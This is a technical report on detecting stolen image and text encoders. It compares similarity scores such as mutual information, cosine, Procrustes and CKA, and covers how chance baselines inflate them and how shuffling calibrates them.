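| CIFAR10 | 0.73–0.89 | 0.12–0.63 | 0.50–0.95 | 0.0001–0.001 |
| SVHN | 0.94–0.96 | 0.84–0.90 | 0.69–0.91 | 0.007–0.015 |
| ImageNet | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.81 | 0.39–0.78 | 0.0018–0.002 |

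For the SVHN victim, the lowest C among these copies is 46 times the highest C among the independent encoders. The two groups are only 0.04 apart on S.

C depends heavily on which images the thief sends. A copy of the CIFAR10 victim made with 500 queries from STL10 had a C of 0.61, while one made with 50,000 queries from SVHN, a set of house-number images, had a C of 0.50. STL10's images resemble CIFAR10's, so the STL10 copy learned to imitate the victim on images like those used for scoring.

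The highest C in the table, 0.95, is for a copy made with 50,000 CIFAR10 queries. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so if the thief never sent the same image twice, at least 40,000 of the queries were the victim's own training images. The score therefore mostly measures how well the copy reproduces vectors it was trained to reproduce, and it might be lower on new images. The copy made with STL10 queries had a higher S, 0.89 against 0.84, and was slightly more accurate on the CIFAR10 task.

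### Where a threshold would have to lie

A threshold separates copies from independent encoders only if it is above every independent encoder's score and below every copy's score. The published scores leave the following ranges.

| Victim | S, copies with the most queries | S, all copies | C, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.63–0.73 | None | 0.001–0.07 |
| SVHN | 0.90–0.94 | None | 0.015–0.24 |
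| ImageNet | 0.81–0.86 | None | 0.002–0.21 |
| All three together | None | None | 0.015–0.07 |

Even for the best copies, no single threshold on S works for all three victims. A threshold of 0.70 suits the CIFAR10 victim but would wrongly flag every independent encoder tested against the other two. Raising it to 0.92 to suit the SVHN victim would mean missing every copy of the CIFAR10 victim. An owner would have to set the threshold separately for each encoder. According to *Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024), a survey and comparison of methods for identifying stolen models, owners need a pool of unrelated models to calibrate the threshold, whether they compare outputs by mutual information or another measure.

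For C, any threshold between 0.015 and 0.07 separates all the copies in the experiment from all the independent encoders. This holds only if the investigator averages the signed cosines. Averaging their absolute values would give an unrelated encoder of width 512 a score of about 0.035, which lies inside that range.

These ranges also come from only three independent encoders for each of the smaller victims and two for the ImageNet victim. *Queries, Representation & Detection* compares methods by the share of stolen models they detect while flagging at most 5% of independent ones. To be 95% confident that a threshold meets that limit, an owner would have to test at least 59 randomly chosen independent encoders and get no false alarms.

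### Copies that score below independent encoders

No threshold on S works for all copies because many weaker copies score below independent encoders. The next table shows this for the SVHN victim, which the thief queried only with CIFAR10 images.

| Encoder compared with the SVHN victim | S | C |
|---|---|---|
| Copy, 500 queries | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Copy, 7,000 queries | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Copy, 8,000 queries | 0.53 | 0.47 |
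| Copy, 10,000 queries | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Copy, 20,000 queries | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Copy, 50,000 queries | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Independent, trained on STL10 | 0.84 | 0.015 |
| Independent, trained on CIFAR100 | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| Independent, trained on CIFAR10 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The copy made with 10,000 queries has an S of 0.69, lower than that of any of the three independent encoders. Its C is 0.52, about 35 times the highest C among them. Dziedzic and colleagues report both scores for 11 copies of this victim and three independent encoders, or 33 pairs of a copy and an independent encoder. The copy has the higher C in all 33 pairs but the higher S in only 15. For the CIFAR10 victim, the copy has the higher S in 21 of 39 pairs, with one tie. These proportions depend on how many weak copies the researchers chose to train, but the high-scoring independent encoders would be a problem whichever copies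 they trained.

S can still be useful in the laboratory. A poor copy may share fewer nearest neighbours with the victim than a good independent encoder does, and a low S then correctly indicates that the copy is poor.

S also rises unevenly with more queries. Between 7,000 and 8,000 queries, it jumped from 0.14 to 0.53, while C rose by only 0.01 and the copy's accuracy on house numbers rose from 69.2% to 72.6%. When the thief used CIFAR10 images to steal from the ImageNet victim, S fell from 0.75 at 8,000 queries to 0.58 at 9,000.

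C has at least one similar reversal. When the thief queried the ImageNet victim with ImageNet images, C fell from 0.51 at 30,000 queries to 0.38 at 50,000, while S rose from 0.76 to 0.91. These copies may differ in more than the number of queries, because the researchers used a loss temperature of 0.1 for thefts with fewer than 50,000 queries and higher values for some larger ones.

### One pair of encoders, two very different scores

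The choice of images can change S as much as a theft does. The independent encoders trained on CIFAR10 and SVHN have published accuracies identical to those of the CIFAR10 and SVHN victims, respectively, on all three downstream tasks. The researchers therefore almost certainly compared the same two encoders twice, swapping which one was the victim.

The mismatch used to calculate S is the same whichever encoder is called the victim. Yet this pair had an S of 0.12 on CIFAR10 images, where its mismatch was 88% of the random encoder's, and 0.90 on SVHN images, where it was only 10%. The difference must come from the images and from how the random encoder handled them. One possible cause is that SVHN contains separate crops of the digits in one house number, and neighbouring crops can look much alike.

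S also seems to depend on the independent encoder's training data. Against the CIFAR10 victim, S was 0.12 for the encoder trained on house numbers, 0.34 for the one trained on STL10 and 0.63 for the one trained on CIFAR100, whose small photographs most resemble CIFAR10's. If S rises as the training data become more alike, an independent encoder trained on the victim's own dataset should score even higher. C was 0.001 or less for all three independent encoders.

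### Changing a copy's output

Dziedzic and colleagues then disguised one copy of each victim in three ways: reordering its coordinates, inserting zeros, or applying what they call a linear transform. Each cell lists S, then C.

| Victim and query images | Unchanged | Reordered | Zeros added | "Transform" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, queried with SVHN | 0.73, 0.504 | 0.74, 0.002 | 0.74, 0.007 | 0.75, 0.504 |
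| SVHN, queried with CIFAR10 | 0.94, 0.69 | 0.94, 0.003 | 0.93, 0.013 | 0.93, 0.69 |
| ImageNet, queried with SVHN | 0.86, 0.39 | 0.86, 0.005 | 0.85, 0.003 | 0.86, 0.39 |

Reordering and adding zeros brought C down to the level of the independent encoders. Zeros at the end of each vector would leave the other coordinates lined up with the victim's, so the drop in C suggests the researchers put the zeros between those coordinates. They do not report how many zeros they added. A large number could have lowered S too, because the formulas behind S include the width.

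The "transform" column covers much less than its name suggests. The researchers' examples are scaling the vectors and adding a constant. Centring and normalising remove both before either score is computed, so C stayed exactly the same. Linear maps can also rotate the vectors or stretch some coordinates more than others. Reordering is a linear map too, and it reduced C to almost zero. The column therefore provides no evidence that either score withstands linear maps in general.

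The table also shows roughly how much S varies between measurements. Reordering leaves every distance unchanged, so it should not change S. But S for the CIFAR10 victim's copy went from 0.73 to 0.74 after reordering, and an appendix lists the unchanged copy at 0.76. A new sample of images or a new random encoder could explain these differences. The largest, 0.03, is close to the 0.04 gap between the SVHN victim's best copies and its highest-scoring independent encoders. Dziedzic and colleagues give no margin of error for S.

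### Does a robust score make up for a discriminating one?

Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that C separates copies from independent encoders more clearly when the thief has not disguised the output, and that S is more robust when the thief has disguised it. All their results support the first conclusion. The second holds for the changes they tested, but they extend it to the "obfuscations that attackers might introduce" in general. A thief can still lower S by stretching some coordinates more than others, as in the earlier example with four images.

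Using both scores together also doesn't reliably separate stolen encoders from independent ones. After reordering, the SVHN victim's copy had an S of 0.94 and a C of 0.003, while the independent encoder trained on CIFAR10 had an S of 0.90 and a C of 0.009. Only the 0.04 difference in S points to theft, since the stolen encoder has the lower C. A high C is informative because theft or a shared origin must have aligned the two encoders' coordinates, but a low C with a high S fits both a disguised copy and an independently trained encoder.

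### What the experiment left out

The most important omission is an independent encoder trained on the victim's dataset. Some independent encoders did share the victim's architecture. Those compared with the ImageNet victim were also ResNet-50s, and the CIFAR10 and SVHN encoders were both ResNet-34s trained with SimCLR.

Separately trained encoders can be expected to resemble each other more when their training data match. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) compares seven ResNet-50s, each trained separately with a different random start or a different way of altering the training images. Their median similarity on an adjusted form of CKA was 0.776, and the score almost always distinguished pairs of these networks from other pairs. CKA and S are different measures, but both compare how two encoders arrange the same images.

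No independent encoder shared a starting checkpoint with the victim either. A shared checkpoint could have raised an independent encoder's C without any theft. The researchers did fine-tune stolen encoders when they evaluated their separate ownership test, but they report neither S nor C for those fine-tuned encoders.

All the copies were trained with the same contrastive loss, and all but one had the victim's architecture. The exception, the copy of the CIFAR10 victim made with STL10 queries, was a smaller ResNet-18 that still returned 512 numbers. No thief gave a copy a narrower output or trained it only on distances. All the encoders processed images, and the researchers left language to future work.

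### An attempt to repeat the experiment

In a 2024 master's thesis at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, *Mutual Information Estimation and Its Utilization in Deep Learning*, Sisák tried to reproduce the results for the CIFAR10 victim. No one else appears to have re-tested S directly. Sisák started from the 2022 paper's code but had to repair it. The script for estimating mutual information contained a syntax error and accepted only ImageNet images, and another part of the code adjusted the learning rate on the wrong schedule.

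Sisák trained victims at four temperatures, and the best reached 84.7% on the CIFAR10 task, compared with the published 87.4%. With 10,000 SVHN queries, Sisák's best stolen copy reached 41.7% on the same task, compared with 55.6% for the published copy. Sisák tried adding layers to either network or both, changing the learning rate and restoring the original schedule, but no copy reached 50%.

Sisák nevertheless estimated the mutual information between the victim and several other encoders. One of these, like the victim, was trained on CIFAR10 and had the same architecture, but it used a temperature of 0.15 instead of 0.2. It had not learned from the victim's outputs, so it provides the comparison missing from the 2022 experiment. Sisák published the estimates in nats, and the last column shows them converted to S with the 2022 formula.

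| Encoder compared with the victim | 2,000 images | 4,000 images | 8,000 images | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim itself | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 1 |
| Separately trained on CIFAR10 | −21.7 | −22.6 | −25.3 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Separately trained on STL10 | −73.2 | −76.3 | −80.7 | 0.73–0.78 |
| Random weights, average of three | −337.1 | −359.1 | −318.8 | 0 |
| Copy, 10,000 SVHN queries | −1,450.6 | −1,394.8 | −1,329.4 | 0 (capped) |

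The separately trained CIFAR10 encoder scores at least 0.90, while the highest published S for a copy of the CIFAR10 victim is 0.89. The two figures come from different victims and different random encoders, so the small gap means little. But an honestly trained encoder can evidently score as high as a successful copy. The 2022 definition would not count this encoder as independent if the training data were private, but CIFAR10 is public, so its maker would have done nothing wrong. Sisák does not report whether the two encoders started from the same random weights, which might have made them more alike.

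The estimates also agree with the earlier formula for the victim's estimated information with itself. For a width of 512, the formula gives 4.8, 5.5 and 6.2 nats at the three sample sizes, the same values Sisák measured.

Sisák concluded that random encoders are an unfit baseline because their estimates varied from −285.6 to −377.3. With 8,000 images, using either extreme instead of the average would give an S of 0.70 or 0.77 for the STL10 encoder, and 0.89 or 0.92 for the second CIFAR10 encoder. These differences are smaller than the gap from the 2022 results, in which Dziedzic and colleagues also compared an STL10 encoder with a CIFAR10 victim but reported an S of 0.34, less than half of what Sisák's estimates give.

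The failed copy's result is harder to interpret. Its estimate was about four times as negative as the random encoder's, which Sisák calls a curiosity. This could happen if the copy gave many CIFAR10 images almost the same vector, because S depends on the ratios of nearest-neighbour distances. The result does not show how a good copy would score, and Sisák did not re-test C.

### Later tests of direct comparison

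*GrOVe* (Waheed, Duddu and Asokan, 2023) 'compares encoders' vectors directly, without using C, for graph data such as papers linked by citations. Its tests included independent encoders with the same training data and architecture as the victim. On six datasets and three architectures, the method distinguished these encoders from copies with few errors of either kind. This is encouraging for C because it suggests that separately trained encoders can produce distinguishable vectors even when their training data match. But the result does not supply a threshold for C, because the encoders and the comparison method both differ from those in the 2022 experiment.

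Nandakumar and Chakrabarti (2026) object in *COPYCOP* that direct comparison of this kind requires vectors of equal width and that a thief can defeat it by rotating the output. They instead compare how the two encoders react to small changes in the input. The owner searches for inputs that can be nudged in a certain direction with almost no effect on the victim's vector. If a copy's output is a smooth, reversible function of the victim's, the same nudge should barely change the copy's output either. An independent encoder should react to it about as much as to any other nudge.

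The test divides the suspect's average reaction to these special nudges by its average reaction to random ones. A ratio near zero indicates a copy. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti found the test accurate on 14 datasets and five architectures, including against copies that had been rotated, rescaled or given a different width. Their proof requires the copying error to be much smaller than the effect of a typical nudge, so it does not cover poor copies. The proof also assumes that independent encoders do not share the victim's insensitive directions. The owner can choose the threshold by training several independent encoders on the victim's data, a comparison the 2022 experiment did not include.

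Dziedzic and other researchers used cosine again in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023), a defence that gives each customer differently transformed vectors. A thief with several accounts would have to convert the vectors from one account's coordinates to another's before combining them. To measure how well this conversion works, the researchers fitted a linear map between the two sets of vectors before computing the cosine distance. Fitting the map first avoids the problem that reordering caused for C, though a flexible map can also make unrelated vectors look more alike. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025) later used the separate ownership test from the 2022 paper as a baseline.

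## Geometric scores that ignore rotation

B4B fits a map before computing the cosine, which is one way to allow for a change of coordinates. Researchers also compare neural networks using several standard scores, each allowing for different changes. All of these scores, and the cosine score C, can be computed from a single matrix.

### The cross-covariance matrix

Let $\hat v_i$ and $\hat s_i$ be the victim's and the suspect's vectors for input $i$, centred and scaled to length 1 as for C. Stack them as the rows of two tables, $\hat V$ and $\hat S$. The cross-covariance matrix is

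$$M=\hat V^{\top}\hat S=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat v_i\hat s_i^{\top}.$$

The entry in row $j$ and column $k$ multiplies the victim's $j$-th coordinate by the suspect's $k$-th for each input and adds up the results. It is large when the two coordinates rise and fall together and near zero when they are unrelated. (Scaling to length 1 can shift the means slightly away from zero, so in practice the vectors need centring again.)

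Suppose a victim returns (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) for four inputs. One copy turns every vector by 90 degrees, so it returns (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0). Another keeps the victim's vectors but swaps those of inputs 2 and 3, so it returns (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). For an exact copy, the rotated copy and the swapped copy, the matrices are

$$M_{\text{exact}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_{\text{rotated}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\-2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_{\text{swapped}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

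The average cosine is the trace of $M$ (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by $N$. It is 1 for the exact copy, 0 for the rotated one and 0.5 for the swapped one. At a width of 512, the trace uses only 512 of the matrix's 262,144 entries. Reordering a copy's coordinates reorders the columns of $M$ and moves the large entries off the diagonal, which is why reordering ruined C in the 2022 experiments.

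### Procrustes similarity

Procrustes similarity is the best average cosine that any orthogonal map $Q$ can achieve. Finding it doesn't require a search. Every matrix can be written as $M=U\Sigma W^{\top}$, where $U$ and $W$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ has non-negative numbers $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. These numbers are the singular values of $M$. The sum of the cosines after applying $Q$ is then

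$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat v_i\cdot Q\hat s_i=\operatorname{tr}(QM^{\top})=\sum_k\sigma_k Z_{kk},\qquad Z=U^{\top}QW.$$

No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the sum is greatest when $Z$ is the identity, which means $Q=UW^{\top}$. Therefore

$$\text{Procrustes similarity}=\frac1N\sum_k\sigma_k .$$

The sum of the singular values is the nuclear norm of $M$. In the example, the singular values are 2 and 2 for both the exact and the rotated copy, so each scores 1. For the swapped copy they are 2 and 0, so it scores 0.5.

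Procrustes similarity is never lower than C, because leaving the vectors unchanged is one of the permitted maps. When Dziedzic and colleagues disguised the copy of the SVHN victim in 2022 by reordering its coordinates, C fell from 0.69 to 0.003. Reordering does not change Procrustes similarity, so that similarity must have been at least 0.69 both before and after.

The score also works when the thief's encoder is narrower than the victim's. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) points out that a rectangular $M$ also has singular values, and that using them is equivalent to padding the lower-dimensional vectors with zeros and then finding the best rotation. Padding alone would pair the coordinates arbitrarily, and the rotation corrects this.

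Harvey and colleagues also show that the angle whose cosine is the Procrustes similarity obeys the triangle inequality. Two products that each score 0.95 against the same public encoder must therefore score at least 0.80 against each other.

### Linear CKA

CKA starts from the similarities within each encoder. Make one table of the dot products $\hat v_i\cdot\hat v_j$ between the victim's vectors for every pair of inputs, and another of $\hat s_i\cdot\hat s_j$ for the suspect. Linear CKA treats each table as one long vector and takes the cosine between them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks, show that the same number comes from $M$:

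$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}(\hat v_i\cdot\hat v_j)(\hat s_i\cdot\hat s_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(\hat v_i\cdot\hat v_j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(\hat s_i\cdot\hat s_j)^2}}=\frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\hat V^{\top}\hat V\rVert_F\,\lVert\hat S^{\top}\hat S\rVert_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert M\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and its square equals $\sum_k\sigma_k^2$. In the example, the denominator is 8 for all three copies. The numerator is 8 for the exact and rotated copies, which gives a CKA of 1, and 4 for the swapped copy, which gives 0.5.

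Procrustes similarity sums the singular values, whereas CKA sums their squares, so the directions in which the vectors vary most dominate CKA. Harvey and colleagues found that the two scores are only loosely related and advise against using them interchangeably.

### Canonical correlations

Canonical correlations remove the effect of how much each direction varies. Before comparing the encoders, the investigator whitens each one, which means applying a linear map that makes its coordinates uncorrelated and equally variable. The canonical correlations $\rho_1,\rho_2,\dots$ are the singular values of the resulting matrix,

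$$(\hat V^{\top}\hat V)^{-1/2}\,M\,(\hat S^{\top}\hat S)^{-1/2}.$$

The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation between any weighted sum of the victim's coordinates and any weighted sum of the suspect's. Each later one is the highest correlation between weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the sums already used.

In the example, whitening only halves $M$. The canonical correlations are 1 and 1 for the exact and rotated copies, and 1 and 0 for the swapped copy. The swapped copy's 1 comes from the first coordinate minus the second, which is 1, −1, −1 and 1 in both victim and copy. Its 0 comes from the sum of the coordinates, which is 1, 1, −1 and −1 in the victim but 1, −1, 1 and −1 in the copy, and these are uncorrelated.

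For Gaussian vectors, canonical correlations determine the mutual information exactly. A pair of Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$ shares $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$ nats. The canonical pairs are uncorrelated with one another, which for Gaussian variables makes them independent, so their contributions add up:

$$I=-\frac12\sum_k\ln(1-\rho_k^2).$$

A correlation of 0.5 contributes 0.14 nats, so 512 of them contribute about 74. One perfect correlation makes the total infinite. For all three copies in the example, the formula would give infinity instead of the exact value, $\ln4$, because it assumes a Gaussian distribution and the four points don't have one.

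CKA, Procrustes similarity and canonical correlation can differ widely on the same pair of encoders, as an original example shows. Suppose two encoders both put nine tenths of each vector's squared length on one axis, pointing one way for indoor photographs and the other way for outdoor ones. Each spreads the remaining tenth evenly over 100 other axes, where the two encoders' values are unrelated. With equal numbers of both kinds of photograph and enough inputs to make chance agreement negligible, CKA is 0.9999, Procrustes similarity is 0.90 and the average canonical correlation is 0.01. An owner who saw only the CKA would think the suspect almost identical to the victim, although the two encoders agree only on whether each photograph was taken indoors or outdoors.

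### The cost of more invariance

Multiplying one encoder's vectors by a positive number doesn't change any of these scores. The table shows which other changes leave them the same. For canonical correlations, the investigator should centre the vectors but not scale each to length 1, since that scaling isn't a linear map. For the mutual information score S, the table's entries apply to equal widths.

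| Score | Reordering | Rotation | General linear map | Any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine score, C | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Procrustes similarity | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Mutual information score, S | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Canonical correlations | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| Exact mutual information | Same | Same | Same | Same |

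A fourth copy shows the effect of a general linear map. It adds the second coordinate to the first, which a customer can undo by subtracting it again. After scaling to length 1, the copy returns (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71), (−1, 0) and (−0.71, −0.71). The next table compares all four copies. S is calculated from $E$, the nearest-neighbour mismatch, and an $E$ of 0 gives a perfect S of 1.

| Copy | Average cosine | Procrustes | CKA | Canonical correlations | $E$ | Exact mutual information (nats) |
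|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Rotated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Second coordinate added to first | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 1, 1 | 0.18 | 1.39 |
| Inputs 2 and 3 swapped | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1.39 |

Only the last row is a real failure to copy, because the vectors of two inputs are swapped, yet exact mutual information is unaffected. S doesn't detect the swap either, because each input still has one neighbour that is nearest in both encoders, at the same distance. Procrustes similarity and CKA detect the swap and are unaffected by the rotation, as an owner would want. But both scores also drop for the third copy, which has lost no information.

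Canonical correlations give the third copy a perfect score, but their extra invariance has a drawback. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score invariant to all invertible linear maps carries no information about an encoder whose width is at least the number of inputs. Suppose there are $N$ inputs, and two encoders of width $d\ge N$ each return $N$ linearly independent vectors. Stack each encoder's vectors as the rows of a matrix, then add $d-N$ further rows to make it square and invertible. If the results are $X'$ and $Y'$, the map $A=X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible and turns the first encoder's vectors into the second's. A score invariant to $A$ must therefore give both encoders the same value against any victim, so it can't distinguish a stolen copy from an honest encoder or a list of random numbers.

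An owner would need many more texts than the 3,072 coordinates of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to get meaningful canonical correlations for that encoder. Even with 20,000 inputs and a width of 512, a linear map between unrelated Gaussian vectors would explain 2.6% of the variance by chance. The formula for Gaussian mutual information would then give about 6.7 nats, when the true value is zero.

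Kornblith and colleagues had a further objection to invariance under all linear maps. Networks trained from different random starting weights tend to share the directions in which their vectors vary most. Whitening hides this similarity because it gives every direction equal weight. The objection doesn't apply to rotations, since an encoder's orientation after training is random. They also rejected mutual information as "not useful" for comparing representations, partly because it is the same for any two layers of a fully invertible network. Dziedzic and colleagues proposed it for stolen encoders three years later.

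CKA was meant to identify corresponding layers in separately trained networks. "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested this on ten copies of a ten-layer image network, trained from different starting weights, by matching each layer to the most similar one in each other copy. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4% and the average canonical correlation 1.4%. The scores differed much less in transformers, whose layers all had the same width. CKA succeeded because it detects what separately trained networks have in common, which is useful for studying networks but causes false alarms when an owner is looking for theft.

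### Why the scores have no natural zero

Of these scores, only the average cosine is close to the expected zero for unrelated encoders. If two encoders return independent Gaussian vectors that vary equally in all directions, with $N=20{,}000$ inputs and $d=512$ dimensions, the average cosine is typically within 0.0003 of zero. CKA is about 0.025, and Procrustes similarity is about $0.85\sqrt{d/N}$, or 0.14, according to a calculation made for this report.

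The difference arises because positive and negative entries cancel in the trace but not in the other two scores. Each entry of $M$ is a sum of $N$ products with random signs. Its average is zero, but the average of its square is not, and there are $d^2$ squares to add. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculate that if every coordinate has variance 1, the squared entries of the cross-covariance matrix (in its usual form, divided by $N-1$) add up to $d^2/(N-1)$ on average. The corresponding sum for an encoder with itself is about $d+d^2/N$. Dividing one by the other gives

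$$\text{CKA of unrelated encoders}\approx\frac{d}{N+d}.$$

This is 0.5 for 1,024 inputs and a width of 1,024, and 0.91 for 300 texts and a width of 3,072. When the width greatly exceeds the number of inputs, almost all the vectors within each encoder are nearly perpendicular. Both tables of dot products then have large numbers on the diagonal, where each vector is paired with itself, and small numbers elsewhere, and this shared pattern alone makes CKA high.

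Width can also inflate the CKA of encoders that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two encoders that share part of a Gaussian signal. Even if their true CKA is 0.25, the measured value approaches 1 as the width grows while the number of inputs stays fixed.

If suspects differ in width, an owner who ranks them by CKA could end up ranking them by width. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote a formula that covers unequal widths. With 1,024 inputs and a victim of width 1,024, it gives a CKA of 0.07 for an unrelated suspect of width 10 and 0.71 for one of width 250,000.

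The outputs of real encoders vary more in some directions than in others, which lowers the baseline. Repeating the derivation for an uneven spread gives a baseline of $r/(N+r)$, where $r$ is the effective number of directions, as defined for the cosine score. With $N=300$ inputs and $r=50$, the baseline is 0.14 regardless of the encoder's width.

This helps explain how *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) could use ordinary CKA to test whether one language model derives from another with only 60 pairs of prompts. The method changes one word in each prompt to reverse its meaning and records how the model's attention shifts, which requires access to the suspect's internals. For Llama-2-7B, this produces 3,072 numbers per pair, so the formula for an equal spread would give unrelated models a CKA of 0.98. The measured CKA was below 0.22 for unrelated model families and above 0.98 for related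 ones. If the formula for uneven spread applies, the attention shifts vary in no more than about 17 effective directions.

### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonal causes most of the inflation, one remedy is to remove it. Let $\mathring G_v$ and $\mathring G_s$ be the two tables of dot products with their diagonals set to zero. Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the sums of their $i$-th rows, and $a$ and $b$ for the sums of all their entries. Debiased CKA uses the quantity

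$$H(v,s)=\frac{1}{N(N-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\mathring G_{v,ij}\,\mathring G_{s,ij}+\frac{ab}{(N-1)(N-2)}-\frac{2}{N-2}\sum_i a_ib_i\right]$$

and equals $H(v,s)/\sqrt{H(v,v)\,H(s,s)}$. The second and third terms correct for centring. The score can range from −1 to 1, and it is close to zero for unrelated encoders of any width.

In the example with four inputs, there are 24 ways to assign the victim's four vectors to the inputs. Eight of them only rotate or reflect the square, so they give a CKA of 1, and the other 16 give 0.5. Random assignment averages 0.67. The swapped copy's 0.5 looks like half a match, but it is the lowest score any assignment can give. Debiased CKA gives the swapped copy −0.5 and averages exactly zero over all 24 assignments.

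Murphy and colleagues found the same problem when they compared image networks with recordings of people's brain activity. Ordinary CKA stayed high even after they shuffled the recordings so they no longer matched the images. Shuffling made no difference for magnetoencephalography recordings. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly matched brain scans.

### Calibration by shuffling

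Debiasing needs a separate derivation for each score, and Procrustes similarity has no standard correction. Gröger and colleagues instead estimate the chance level by shuffling, which works for any score. For two encoders, the method has five steps.

1. Compute the score on correctly matched vectors, $s_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Randomly reassign the suspect's vectors among the inputs and compute the score again. Repeat this $J$ times. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
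3. Pool all $J+1$ scores and sort them from lowest to highest. For a 5% significance level, the threshold $\tau$ is the score at position $0.95(J+1)$, rounded up. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is 1 plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as $s_{\text{obs}}$, divided by $J+1$. With 200 shuffles, it can't be lower than 0.005.
5. Rescale the score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

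$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Suppose one suspect has a CKA of 0.95 on 300 texts with a threshold of 0.91, and another has a CKA of 0.50 on 20,000 texts with a threshold of 0.03. Their calibrated scores are 0.44 and 0.48, so the second suspect has a slightly higher calibrated score despite its much lower raw CKA.

Shuffling also shows when there are too few inputs to detect a copy. In the four-input example, a third of all assignments give a perfect CKA, so even an exact copy would have a p-value of about one third.

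In tests on synthetic data, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. When the vectors were unrelated, the calibrated score exceeded zero in at most 5% of trials, as the theory guarantees. The guarantee requires the inputs to be interchangeable. SVHN may break this condition because it contains separate crops of the same house number. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling in a way that preserves such groups.

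Researchers who can see inside both networks often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers give 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be well above the average. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply the same shuffle to all layers, record the highest score from each shuffle, and calibrate the reported score against those. An owner who tries several versions of the victim, or several sets of test inputs, and reports only the best match needs the same correction.

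The main limitation of shuffling in theft cases is that it breaks every connection between the two encoders, including the one that comes from processing the same photograph. A score above the threshold therefore shows only that the encoders respond to the inputs in related ways. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of an image encoder and a language model, giving the image encoder a picture and the language model its caption. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both CKA and a measure of shared neighbours, although none of the language models is a copy of an image encoder.

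### What calibration did to claims of convergence

Gröger and colleagues developed the method to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. If so, high similarity between capable encoders would be normal and only weak evidence of copying.

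Part of the evidence was that more capable language models had higher CKA with image encoders. But more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, and greater width and depth both raise CKA by chance. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, using models whose widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of images. For each score, they correlated a language model's capability with its similarity to the image encoders. They computed Procrustes similarity for a smaller set of 48 pairs.

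| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The last score is the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, averaged over inputs. For $k$ neighbours and $N$ inputs, its chance level is $k/(N-1)$, which is about 0.01 in this experiment. The chance level doesn't depend on width, so calibration hardly changes the score. Gröger and colleagues concluded that capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall geometry.

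Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the second half of this conclusion. They argue that calibrating the highest score over all layers can itself remove a real trend, because the chance level of that maximum grows with the effective number of directions. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85, a drop they could predict from each model's properties alone. When they compared fixed middle or final layers instead, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction. They regard global convergence as an open question. The correction for width still applies to stolen encoders, but the dispute matters less there because an owner normally sees only the suspect's final output and has no layers to choose from.

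Neighbour overlap also has a weakness, because it depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that overlap between image and text models fell by a factor of up to 50 as the collection grew, while overlap between two models of the same kind at most halved. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to scale. In a larger collection, the ten nearest neighbours are closer, so the score tests agreement on finer distinctions. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed nearly constant. S always uses a single nearest neighbour, so it tests the finest distinctions the collection allows, and owners who use different numbers of images measure slightly different things.

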